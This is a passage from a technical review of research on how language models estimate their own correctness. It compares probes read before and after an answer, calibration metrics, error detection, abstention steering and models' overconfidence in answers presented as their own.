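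When the model samples its answers, there is also a limit to how well any pre-answer probe can do. The pre-answer state is identical for every attempt at a question, so it can't reveal which attempts will succeed. Imagine that a model gets half of its questions right 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A perfect probe would output exactly 0.8 or 0.2. Now pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. With probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, the correct one comes from an easier question and the wrong one from a harder question, and the probe ranks them properly. With probability 0.32, both come from the same group and tie. The AUROC is

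$$0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.80,$$

even though the probe has the chances exactly right. Only a later reading can do better, and in *HARISSA* (2026), for example, the AUROC on medical questions was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it.

### Recognising a name

A probe could predict whether a model will answer correctly by detecting whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question, how hard the question is for language models in general, or how likely this particular model is to succeed. There is good causal evidence that models represent whether they recognise the person or thing they are asked about.

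Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested what Gemma 2 models could recall about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation vector into a small number of directions from a large learned set. At the last token of the name, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, and the same directions did this for all four kinds of entity. One "unknown" direction responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

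Steering along these directions changed whether the model answered. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all questions, even one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were very large, about twice as long as the residual stream itself. But the researchers also found a plausible mechanism. Certain attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and the "unknown" direction made those heads pay less attention to the name. Recognizing a name in the middle of the question can therefore affect what information reaches the pre-answer state.

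Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Haiku tends to refuse by default, and "known entity" features suppress this tendency. If those features become active for a name that the model has seen but knows little about, it may make something up.

A model can recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. In the forum post, Gemma 2 2B, prompted in Arabic, confidently put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong answer. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a direction that predicts errors directly, at the end of the prompt and with refusals excluded. The best one in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to news reports in which the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information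 in general rather than only gaps in the model's own knowledge.

Name recognition can't explain all of the results above. Simple sums and most programming tasks don't depend on knowing about a named person or place, yet probes predict success on them. P(IK) also changes with information in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

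### Hard in general, or hard for this model

The article makes the rodeo question easier for anyone, so the result doesn't show that the model was forecasting its own performance. To tell whether a model is doing that or judging how hard a question is in general, researchers need questions that are harder for one answerer than for another.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well probes could rank problems by their difficulty for people and by a model's own success rate. They used about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. The probes reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Some of that gap probably comes from noisier labels, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rates from only five attempts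 per problem. Still, a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, and the model's difficulty ordering differed more from the human one as the model reasoned more.

This shows that the signal isn't just human difficulty. It could still be difficulty for language models in general, which is what swapping one model for another can test. Ji and colleagues used Mistral 7B's activations to predict Llama 2's hallucinations:

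| Task | Accuracy with Llama 2's own state | Accuracy with Mistral's state |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Question answering | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Summarisation | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Translation | 76.9% | 73.1% |

Llama 2's own state gave better predictions every time, but always by less than four points. Most of what the probe used was evidently also available in a different model that had read the same query. However, the two models probably share much of their knowledge, so a genuine forecast of Mistral's own performance would also predict Llama 2's fairly well.

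Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at questions where two models disagreed. They trained two models, A and B, with the same design and 12 billion parameters each, on different mixtures of text. On the TriviaQA test set, A alone got 650 questions right and B alone got 826.

| Model | Mean P(IK) where it alone was right | Mean P(IK) where only the other model was right |
|---|---|---|
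| A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B | 0.477 | 0.409 |

A and B each gave higher P(IK) values to the questions that it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have ranked the two groups of questions in the same order. The differences are 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, so the part of P(IK) specific to each model is real but small. Each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. B's successes were easier to predict starting from B than from A (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but for A's successes the starting model made no difference.

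*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that early in the reasoning, activations add little to forecasts of correctness across questions once the forecasts account for difficulty. Even the small difference between A and B could arise without either model assessing its own abilities, since they were trained on different texts and each would recognise some names that the other didn't.

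## What the finished answer adds to the estimate

After a model has answered, different attempts at the same question no longer share one internal state, so a probe can score each attempt separately. How much this should improve the estimate depends largely on whether the model samples its answers or always gives the same one.

### Two targets

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues give the two estimates separate targets. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning, $\hat y$ for the answer, and $c$ for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The success rate on the prompt and the chance that one particular response is correct are then

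$$a = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad b = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat y).$$

Suppose both estimates are ideal. If $\pi(z,\hat y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes a given response, then

$$a = \sum_{z,\hat y} \pi(z,\hat y \mid x)\; b(x,z,\hat y),$$

so the pre-answer estimate is the average of the post-answer estimates. The gain in accuracy follows from expanding the Brier score:

$$(a-c)^2 = (a-b)^2 + 2(a-b)(b-c) + (b-c)^2.$$

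For any given response, $a$ and $b$ are fixed and $c$ is equal to $b$ on average, so the middle term averages to zero. That leaves

$$E[(a-c)^2] - E[(b-c)^2] = E[(b-a)^2].$$

The Brier score improves by exactly the mean squared difference between the estimates made before and after the answer, so the finished answer adds nothing if the two estimates are always the same.

If a model solves a maths problem in 60% of its attempts, the best estimate of its chance of success before each attempt is 0.6. Someone who knows the solution would change this to 1 after a correct answer and 0 after a wrong one. A more realistic judge might use an imperfect check. If 60% of attempts pass the check, and 90% of those are correct compared with 15% of those that fail, the judge's estimate becomes 0.9 after a pass and 0.15 after a fail. These estimates still average 0.6 across all attempts.

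| Estimate after the answer | Brier score before | Brier score after | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.240 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 or 0.15 | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.135 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.000 |

A fall from 0.6 to 0.15 in a single run is therefore no sign that anything has gone wrong, since a good estimate should fall when an attempt fails the check. But if average confidence over many attempts is higher or lower after the answer than before it, at least one of the two estimates must be inaccurate.

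### Training a model to state both

Finlay and colleagues trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write one confidence figure before thinking and another after answering. Each model made 32 attempts at each training problem. The training rewarded the first figure for being close to the fraction of attempts that were correct, and the second for being close to 1 if that attempt was correct or 0 if it was wrong. Both figures are stated in the model's output rather than read from its activations.

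When the smaller model was asked whose secretary Della Street was, its confidence rose from 20% before it answered to 90% after it recalled Perry Mason. On a problem about the spread of flu, its confidence fell from 80% to 30% after it set up an equation with no whole-number solution and guessed 14 (the correct answer is 13). The table gives average confidence on maths and trivia questions.

| Model and questions | Before, correct | Before, wrong | After, correct | After, wrong |
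|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.785 | 0.626 | 0.835 | 0.545 |
| 7B, trivia | 0.641 | 0.514 | 0.813 | 0.540 |
| 30B, maths | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.868 | 0.646 |
| 30B, trivia | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.797 | 0.525 |

In every row, correct and wrong answers are further apart after the answer than before it. But average confidence changed differently in the two models. The 7B model solved 78% of the maths problems, and its average confidence rose from about 75% to 77%, so it was close to the model's accuracy both times. The 30B model solved 82%, and its average confidence fell from about 93% to 83%. Much of that fall corrects an initial estimate that was too high on almost every problem, so it is little help in judging any particular answer. The 30B model got only 5% right on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its average confidence there fell from 88% to about 45%, which is still far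 too high.

The larger model's first figure may be poor because that figure is hard to train. All 32 attempts at a problem share the same target for it, so if the model keeps writing similar figures, the attempts earn similar rewards and the model has little to learn from. To address this, Finlay and colleagues began by training only the first figure, for 400 steps in the smaller model but only 100 in the larger one.

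They also swapped the targets, training the first figure on individual outcomes and the second on the success rate. In principle this should do little harm to the first figure. The best single guess about an event that happens 60% of the time is 0.6, so training on individual outcomes still leads to the success rate, only with more noise. The swap should harm the second figure more, because training now pulls it towards the success rate whether or not the attempt was correct. Its calibration error rose on all three test sets outside maths, in both models, going from 0.111 to 0.256 for the 30B model on trivia. The AUROC there hardly changed (0.857 to 0.840), probably because knowing which questions are hard is enough to rank most answers.

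### When the prompt fixes the answer

Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The success rate on a prompt is then either 1 or 0, so the two ideal estimates are identical. A real probe may still do better after the answer. Similarly, a person's habits and the numbers in a long sum may determine in advance whether they will get it right, but the easiest way to find out is to let them do it. Any genuine gain must therefore come from the extra computation the model does while answering.

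*Future Confidence Distillation* used greedy decoding throughout. Kale tested five open-weight models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters on nine datasets, three each for facts, logic and maths. One linear probe predicted correctness from the state before the answer, and another from the state after it. Kale then trained a third, "distilled" predictor, which reads the pre-answer state but learns to reproduce the output of the post-answer probe. These are the average AUROCs:

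| Questions | Pre-answer probe | Distilled predictor | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The post-answer probe did best in all three areas. The distilled predictor (middle column) reads the same activations as the pre-answer probe, so its advantage over that probe can't come from seeing the answer. The information was already in the activations, but the pre-answer probe had failed to learn it from right-or-wrong labels. Using the table's averages, distillation closes 58% of the gap between the two probes on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on maths. Kale gives 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps from averaging the ratios for each model. On either set of figures, a good part of the apparent benefit of waiting for the answer comes from the pre-answer probe being poorly trained.

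The distilled predictor's graded targets probably help for the same reason that training on failure rates does. The two pre-answer predictors also use different kinds of regression, but this is unlikely to be the explanation, at least for calibration. When Kale trained the distilled predictor's kind of regression directly on the labels, the resulting predictor was worse calibrated than the ordinary probe.

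Kale also reports that distillation works with as few as 25 examples, beating an ordinary pre-answer probe trained on the same number. That comparison favors distillation, because the post-answer probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full set of about a thousand labelled answers, giving the distilled predictor indirect access to all of them.

The rest of the gap may not be due to the answer either, because Kale read the two states after different instructions. Before the model answered, Kale told it not to solve the problem and to think about the problem's complexity, the number of steps and how it might fail. Afterwards, Kale told it only that it had already answered and should estimate the probability of being correct.

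The gain also varied between models. On maths, Qwen3-32B's AUROC was higher after the answer than before it at every layer tested, for example 0.75 against 0.64 at layer 24. For Qwen3-7B, it changed by no more than 0.03 at any layer.

### When the model samples its answers

When a model samples its answer, its state after answering adds more to the estimate. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network, CoCal, to estimate confidence from the activations of Qwen3-8B. The network learned from the maths attempts Qwen3-8B made during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program marks its answers. They tested CoCal on five maths datasets and, without retraining, on five sets of factual questions.

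| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.785 | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| Facts | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.268 | 0.104 |

Ni and colleagues expected a gap. The increase in AUROC on maths is about three times the one Kale found with greedy decoding. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the studies used different models, questions and training methods, so sampling may not be the reason for it.

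Ni and colleagues also point out that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer, because the two versions were trained on different targets. The pre-answer version was trained to predict the success rate over eight attempts. The post-answer version in the table was trained to predict 0 for a wrong answer and the success rate for a correct one. If the model solved a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for each correct attempt was 0.75, although the ideal estimate for a correct answer is 1. This choice of target seems to have mattered little for ranking, since a version trained on plain right-or-wrong labels had an AUROC of 0.896 on maths and 0.726 on facts.

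The post-answer network also received more input. It used the final token's activations and an average over the whole response, while the pre-answer network used only the last prompt token's activations. But in a separate test on maths, the final token alone did as well as the combination (0.900 against 0.896), so the average doesn't explain the gap.

Calibration improved much more on factual questions than on maths. Both probes had been trained only on maths, and the pre-answer probe was badly miscalibrated when the subject changed, as probes that read only the question often are. A finished answer may contain signs of error that are more similar across subjects.

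On a sample of maths problems, the pre-answer estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds on average, and the post-answer one took between one and four minutes, nearly all of it spent writing the answer. For a developer deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model, the pre-answer estimate may be the only useful one, even though it is weaker.

### A target that doesn't depend on the answer

Some probes estimate a property of the prompt, and for these the theory predicts little or no benefit from waiting for the answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) provide an early example in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. To measure semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and computed the entropy $H$ from each group's share of the answers. If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If six mean one thing and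 four mean another, it is about 0.67. The value depends on the model and the question but not on which answer the model happens to give.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low for Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 models on four question-answering datasets. AUROCs were between 0.7 and 0.95 at the last token of a short answer, and only slightly lower at the last token of the prompt. Probes trained on correctness also did about equally well at both positions. The greedily decoded answers averaged about 15 characters, so the models did little computation between the two readings.

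The highest scores should be discounted somewhat. The BioASQ dataset mixes yes-or-no questions with open ones, and answers to yes-or-no questions have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well there by recognising the type of question. Kossen and colleagues found better evidence that the probes track uncertainty when they added to each trivia question a passage containing its answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained on prompts with such passages.

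Entropy probes also transferred to new datasets better than correctness probes, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. So much of the success of a probe that reads a finished answer may come from detecting uncertainty about the question, which a probe could already detect before the model answered.

### Stated confidence in two commercial models

Researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so they can only ask these models to state their confidence as a number. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they solved a problem, and again after showing them the problem with their own answer.

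| Model and questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude, maths | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

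Most of the AUROCs rose by less than their margins of error. The exception is Claude's result on maths, where its confidence beforehand was no better than guessing. But Kale limited outputs to 450 tokens, which is short for a worked solution. If some solutions were cut off before reaching an answer, Claude could have detected those failures afterwards without judging the maths.

On logic puzzles, Claude's confidence became less informative after it answered. An ideal judge would do no worse with more information, so this would be a failure of judgement, perhaps because a long argument is persuasive even when it is wrong. But the evidence is shaky. *Future Confidence Distillation* reports the same fall in AUROC, from 0.77 to 0.70, but an improvement in calibration error, from 0.34 to 0.27. Nearly all the two papers' other figures for these two models agree to two decimal places, so one of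 the calibration figures is probably a mistake.

Kale repeated the tests in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the questions changed the calibration error by at most about 0.05. The models did much worse on 201 new questions about local events, written by native speakers. On these, GPT-5.4's calibration error fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 after, and Claude's fell from 0.378 to 0.255. Answering had made almost no difference to calibration on English trivia. A model may not be able to tell that a question about a tree-felling dispute in Nashik is harder than ordinary trivia until it tries to recall the details. The local questions also differed in other ways, including how people graded them, so their subject may not be the only cause of the difference.

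Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence both before answering (0.837) and after (0.758). The size of the change didn't distinguish these answers from those with gaps in knowledge or faulty reasoning ($p = 0.366$).

### Correctness during the reasoning

A model that reasons at length may reach several answers before it settles on one, so researchers can measure its internal state at points between the prompt and the end of the response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning of six open-weight models into chunks, starting a new one at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". They merged some chunks so that each contained an intermediate answer, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark each answer right or wrong. They then applied a probe to the activations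 at the end of each chunk.

The probe's AUROC was 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. For a larger Qwen model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. The same method did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which hasn't had this training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to reason at length strengthens the signal.

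They also trained a probe to predict, from partway through a chunk, whether the answer would be correct. On competition maths, the Llama model's probe reached a peak accuracy of 79%. Its accuracy was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower just before the end. Most of the improvement came at the very start and just before the answer. According to Kale, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) also found that correctness was readable at intermediate stages.

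These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a probe that always predicted "correct" would have scored about 77%, the share of chunks that contained a correct answer. The training also gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which tends to lower accuracy. The AUROC of 0.84 is therefore a better guide to how well the probe worked at the end of a chunk.

The early readings also have a simpler explanation than foresight. A chunk that begins with "wait" often rechecks an answer the model has just given, and often reaches the same one. A probe at the start of the chunk could then succeed by detecting whether the previous answer was correct. This can't easily account for the improvement just before the new answer, because the previous answer was available from the start of the chunk.

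Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the reasoning at the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama model used 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every response after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

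A fixed threshold works only if the probe's probabilities are well calibrated, and good calibration is harder to achieve on new problems than a good ranking. The probe trained on competition maths still had an AUROC of 0.76 on the harder AIME problems, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.28.

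## How a model judges the answer it has given

A probe that predicts errors from the post-answer state is useful to a developer, but the model may not use the same information. In trivia experiments, changing the state just after the answer changed the model's rating of how sure it was, but changing the state just before the answer did not. Other self-reports, such as whether the model meant to give an answer at all, seem to depend on earlier states.

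### When the model works out its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier. After the answer came a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The pre-answer state is the model's internal state at the answer colon, which comes just before the answer. The model picks its rating at the final colon, the rating colon. Gemma had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

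Gemma might compute its confidence at the rating colon, by looking back at the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this the just-in-time hypothesis. Or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete and look up the result when someone asks, which they call cached retrieval. The line break can distinguish the two, because its state can't depend on instructions that come after it. If a confidence signal there affects the rating, Gemma didn't compute that signal in response to the instructions. (The prompt does begin by saying that the model will see an answer it gave earlier, which may hint that a judgement is coming.)

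### Changing one state at a time

The researchers steered and patched the states at several positions. They also noised states, replacing each with the average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. Noising removes the information specific to the current question, which tests whether the model needs that information at that position.

| Position | Steering | Confidence restored by patching | Noising |
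|---|---|---|---|
| Answer colon | No effect | None | No effect |
| Line break after the answer | Strongest at layers 21–25 | 24% at layer 25 | Partly disrupts the rating |
| Token after the line break | No effect | None | No effect |
| Rating colon | Strongest at layers 30–35 | Nearly all, in late layers | Partly disrupts the rating |

In the patching test, scrambling the answer tokens pushed Gemma's rating down to the lowest class. The high recovery at the rating colon means little, because the model produces its rating directly from that state. Recovery at the line break was a modest 24%, but every other position was still based on a scrambled answer. Steering also worked at the last answer token.

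The state at the line break might also carry the content of the answer, with confidence following from that. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues took the line-break state from a question where Gemma's confidence was low and inserted it into one where its confidence was high, leaving the second question and its answer unchanged. Gemma's confidence rating fell, and the opposite swap raised it. To control for the disruption that any foreign state causes, they also swapped states between questions with similar ratings, and they matched the questions and answers for length. I find this the most convincing of the experiments, because a state that carried only the content of another answer shouldn't shift the rating in a consistent direction.

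### From the answer to the rating

The researchers then traced the route by blocking attention, which means setting the weight $A_{ij}$ to zero so that position $i$ can't read from position $j$. They used a shorter prompt with a rating scale of 0 to 9 and blocked attention in twelve layers at a time.

- Stopping the rating colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control.
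- Stopping it from reading the line break changed up to 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36.
- Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28.

This is consistent with a signal passing from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. With the original prompt, however, blocking the rating colon's access to the line break had no effect. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that some of these tokens relay the signal.

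Those tokens can also attend to the answer directly. When the researchers blocked every later token from attending to any part of the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. So the line break carries much of the information but probably not all of it, and some of the assessment may still happen after the request. The blocking results show that the rating colon doesn't compute the whole assessment by itself, but they don't rule out late computation. Kumaran and colleagues accept that cached retrieval is probably the main route but not the only one.

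The results were broadly similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and on maths questions, though the swap effect on MMLU wasn't statistically significant. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, was a partial exception, because patching and swapping the line-break state worked but adding noise to it had no effect. Probes read confidence more accurately as the reasoning went on, and did about as well at its last token as at the line break, so the information could probably reach the rating colon from elsewhere.

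### How much confidence is readable before the answer

The Magistral result calls for caution about the answer colon too, because noising can fail at a position the model uses. But steering and patching also failed at the answer colon, on the same questions where they worked at the line break. Although the state at the answer colon determines the first word of the answer, it seems to have little or no direct influence on the confidence Gemma later reports.

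The model's internal state at the answer colon contains some information about the rating. Kumaran and colleagues measured this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that a probe accounts for. A probe that always guesses the average rating scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. $R^2$ was about 0.2 at the answer colon and about 0.75 at the line break.

The paper also reports that activations at the line break explain 38% of the variation in ratings, while the probabilities of the answer tokens explain 10%. These figures answer a different question. The researchers summarised the token probabilities in six ways, such as their average and their minimum on a log scale, and calculated how much the activations add:

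$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38.$$

So 38% is what the activations explain beyond the six measures. That doesn't fully explain the difference from 0.75. If the activations alone can reach 0.75, a probe given both the activations and the log-probabilities should reach at least that, but here it reached only 0.48.

The paper doesn't explain why the two results differ. The reason is probably that the two analyses set different penalties to keep the probe's weights small. The 38% analysis fixed the penalty at 1, while the before-and-after comparison used the value that worked best at the answer colon. With 5,376 numbers in each state and only 3,000 questions, a weak penalty would let the probe fit noise and do worse on new questions. It is safe to compare 0.2 with 0.75, or 38% with 10%, but not 0.75 with 10%.

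Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating isn't just a readout of token probabilities. Even the weak signal at the answer colon explains about twice as much as their six measures combined. This evidence supports the conclusion for linear combinations of the six measures, but it doesn't rule out that the rating is a more complicated function of what the model computed while choosing its words.

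Gemma's rating of its answer contains information beyond the token probabilities, but it doesn't predict correctness any better than they do. The rating had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer tokens.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about whether people's confidence in a decision comes from the same signal that produced the decision (a first-order account) or from a partly separate evaluation of it (a second-order account).

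The difference matters for noticing mistakes. Suppose a model gives "burrow" a probability of 0.5 as the name for a hare's nest and "form" a probability of 0.3, so it answers "burrow". Write $p$ for these probabilities and $a_1$ for the chosen answer. By definition,

$$p(a_1) \ge p(a) \quad \text{for every other answer } a.$$

If confidence is simply $p$, it can never show that a different answer would have been better. A second-order system computes another set of probabilities, $q$, once it has access to the finished answer. If $q(\text{form}) = 0.6$ and $q(\text{burrow}) = 0.2$, for example, the system can detect that its answer, "burrow", was a mistake. Similarly, someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that the one they just said is wrong.

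A first-order system can still report low confidence in its answer. If its best answer has a probability of only 0.3, it can correctly report that the answer is probably wrong, but it can't rate another answer higher. Evidence for a second-order process therefore has to show more than low confidence, for example that the model's reported confidence doesn't follow the probabilities that produced the answer.

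### Noticing its own mistakes

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether that answer was correct, and asked for a second one. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling couldn't explain a different second answer.

Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. In a batch of 1,000 answers with the same accuracy, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong answers and about 15 of the 755 correct ones, so about 84% of its rejections would be right.

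The researchers summarise this with $d'$, which measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case regardless of any tendency to say yes:

$$d' = z(\text{correct answers accepted}) - z(\text{wrong answers accepted}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would score 0. Gemma scored 1.67. With wrong answers that it hadn't given itself, it scored between 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A model's own mistakes are naturally the answers it finds most tempting, so the gap doesn't show that it is biased in their favour.

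Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones Gemma would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), but its earlier stated confidence did so fairly well (0.737). A probe at the line break reached 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis. This is good evidence that the rejections depend on something other than the token probabilities. However, the stated confidence and the verdict are both ratings of the same answer, so anything that affects Gemma's ratings in general would help one predict the other, even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

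Gemma's accuracy rose slightly, from 75.5% on its first answers to 79.2% on its second. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. Only about a third of the changed answers became correct in either case, so rejecting a wrong answer didn't mean that Gemma could give a correct one. Some of the improvement could also come from the new prompt, which might switch the order of two almost equally probable answers without Gemma evaluating either.

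Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict which corrections would succeed. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe at the line break had a weak AUROC of 0.614, while a combination of stated confidence and other outputs did no better than chance. The probe reached 0.81 to 0.86 when the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers from elsewhere, but those questions include many that Gemma can normally answer, so the probe could succeed by detecting which questions Gemma can answer. The result in Qwen 2.5 7B is more persuasive because the probe's AUROC was 0.774 on the model's own mistakes, compared with 0.568 for the model's outputs.

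The causal tests were less clear than the ones on stated confidence. Scrambling the answer reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a set of 1,000 questions. Restoring the line break raised it to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. But noising the line break alone did nothing, because the last answer token carries much of the same information. Noising both did more damage in the middle layers than noising the answer token alone. The line break is therefore enough to support error detection in Gemma, but not necessary for it.

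### Deciding not to answer

Confidence might also affect whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) converted 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first recorded each model's answers and the probabilities it assigned to them, then added a fifth option, to abstain. In the new prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

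GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second round, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, and the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

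The models only loosely followed instructions to abstain below a given confidence level. When the instructions set the threshold at about 46%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at 80% confidence. The original wording had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold.

In the causal test, Gemma's pre-answer state was steered at the last prompt token. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence.

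That is a large effect, but it is hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the steering vector. They averaged the model's states on 25 questions with a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions with a small gap. The vector therefore partly represents how close the model is to choosing option 5. They added it at the position where the model chooses between options 1 and 5, so it could change the choice without changing any general sense of confidence.

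Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect of steering to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options. But the model chooses by comparing the probabilities that measure this confidence, so this explanation nearly restates the result. The accuracy of the answers Gemma gave fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, as expected if steering made it attempt questions it would normally avoid.

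The evidence from stated confidence avoids this problem. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model to rate its first-round answer. In all four models they analysed, the rating helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the answer probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. So whatever the rating measures seems related to what the models do, but this evidence is only correlational.

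The pre-answer state also predicted the rating better here than in the trivia experiment, with an $R^2$ of 0.39 instead of about 0.2. At the end of the question, before the options, the $R^2$ was close to zero. Once the model has read the options, it can start assessing them before it picks one.

### Confidence in answers presented as its own

A model that accepts 68% of its wrong answers may be biased towards its own work, or it may lack the knowledge to reject them. To separate these explanations, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this with MMLU questions in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They put an answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct.

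They asked about the model's confidence in three ways. For P(True), they asked whether the answer was correct and used the probability the model gave to "true". For the other two, they asked for a percentage or for a phrase such as "somewhat high". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn.

| Method | Average of six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
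|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The size of the bias varied a lot. With the percentage prompt, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The bias also appeared, though it was usually smaller, on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the percentage prompt uses "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

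Sycophancy should have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model is confident in its own answer because it wouldn't have produced that answer otherwise.

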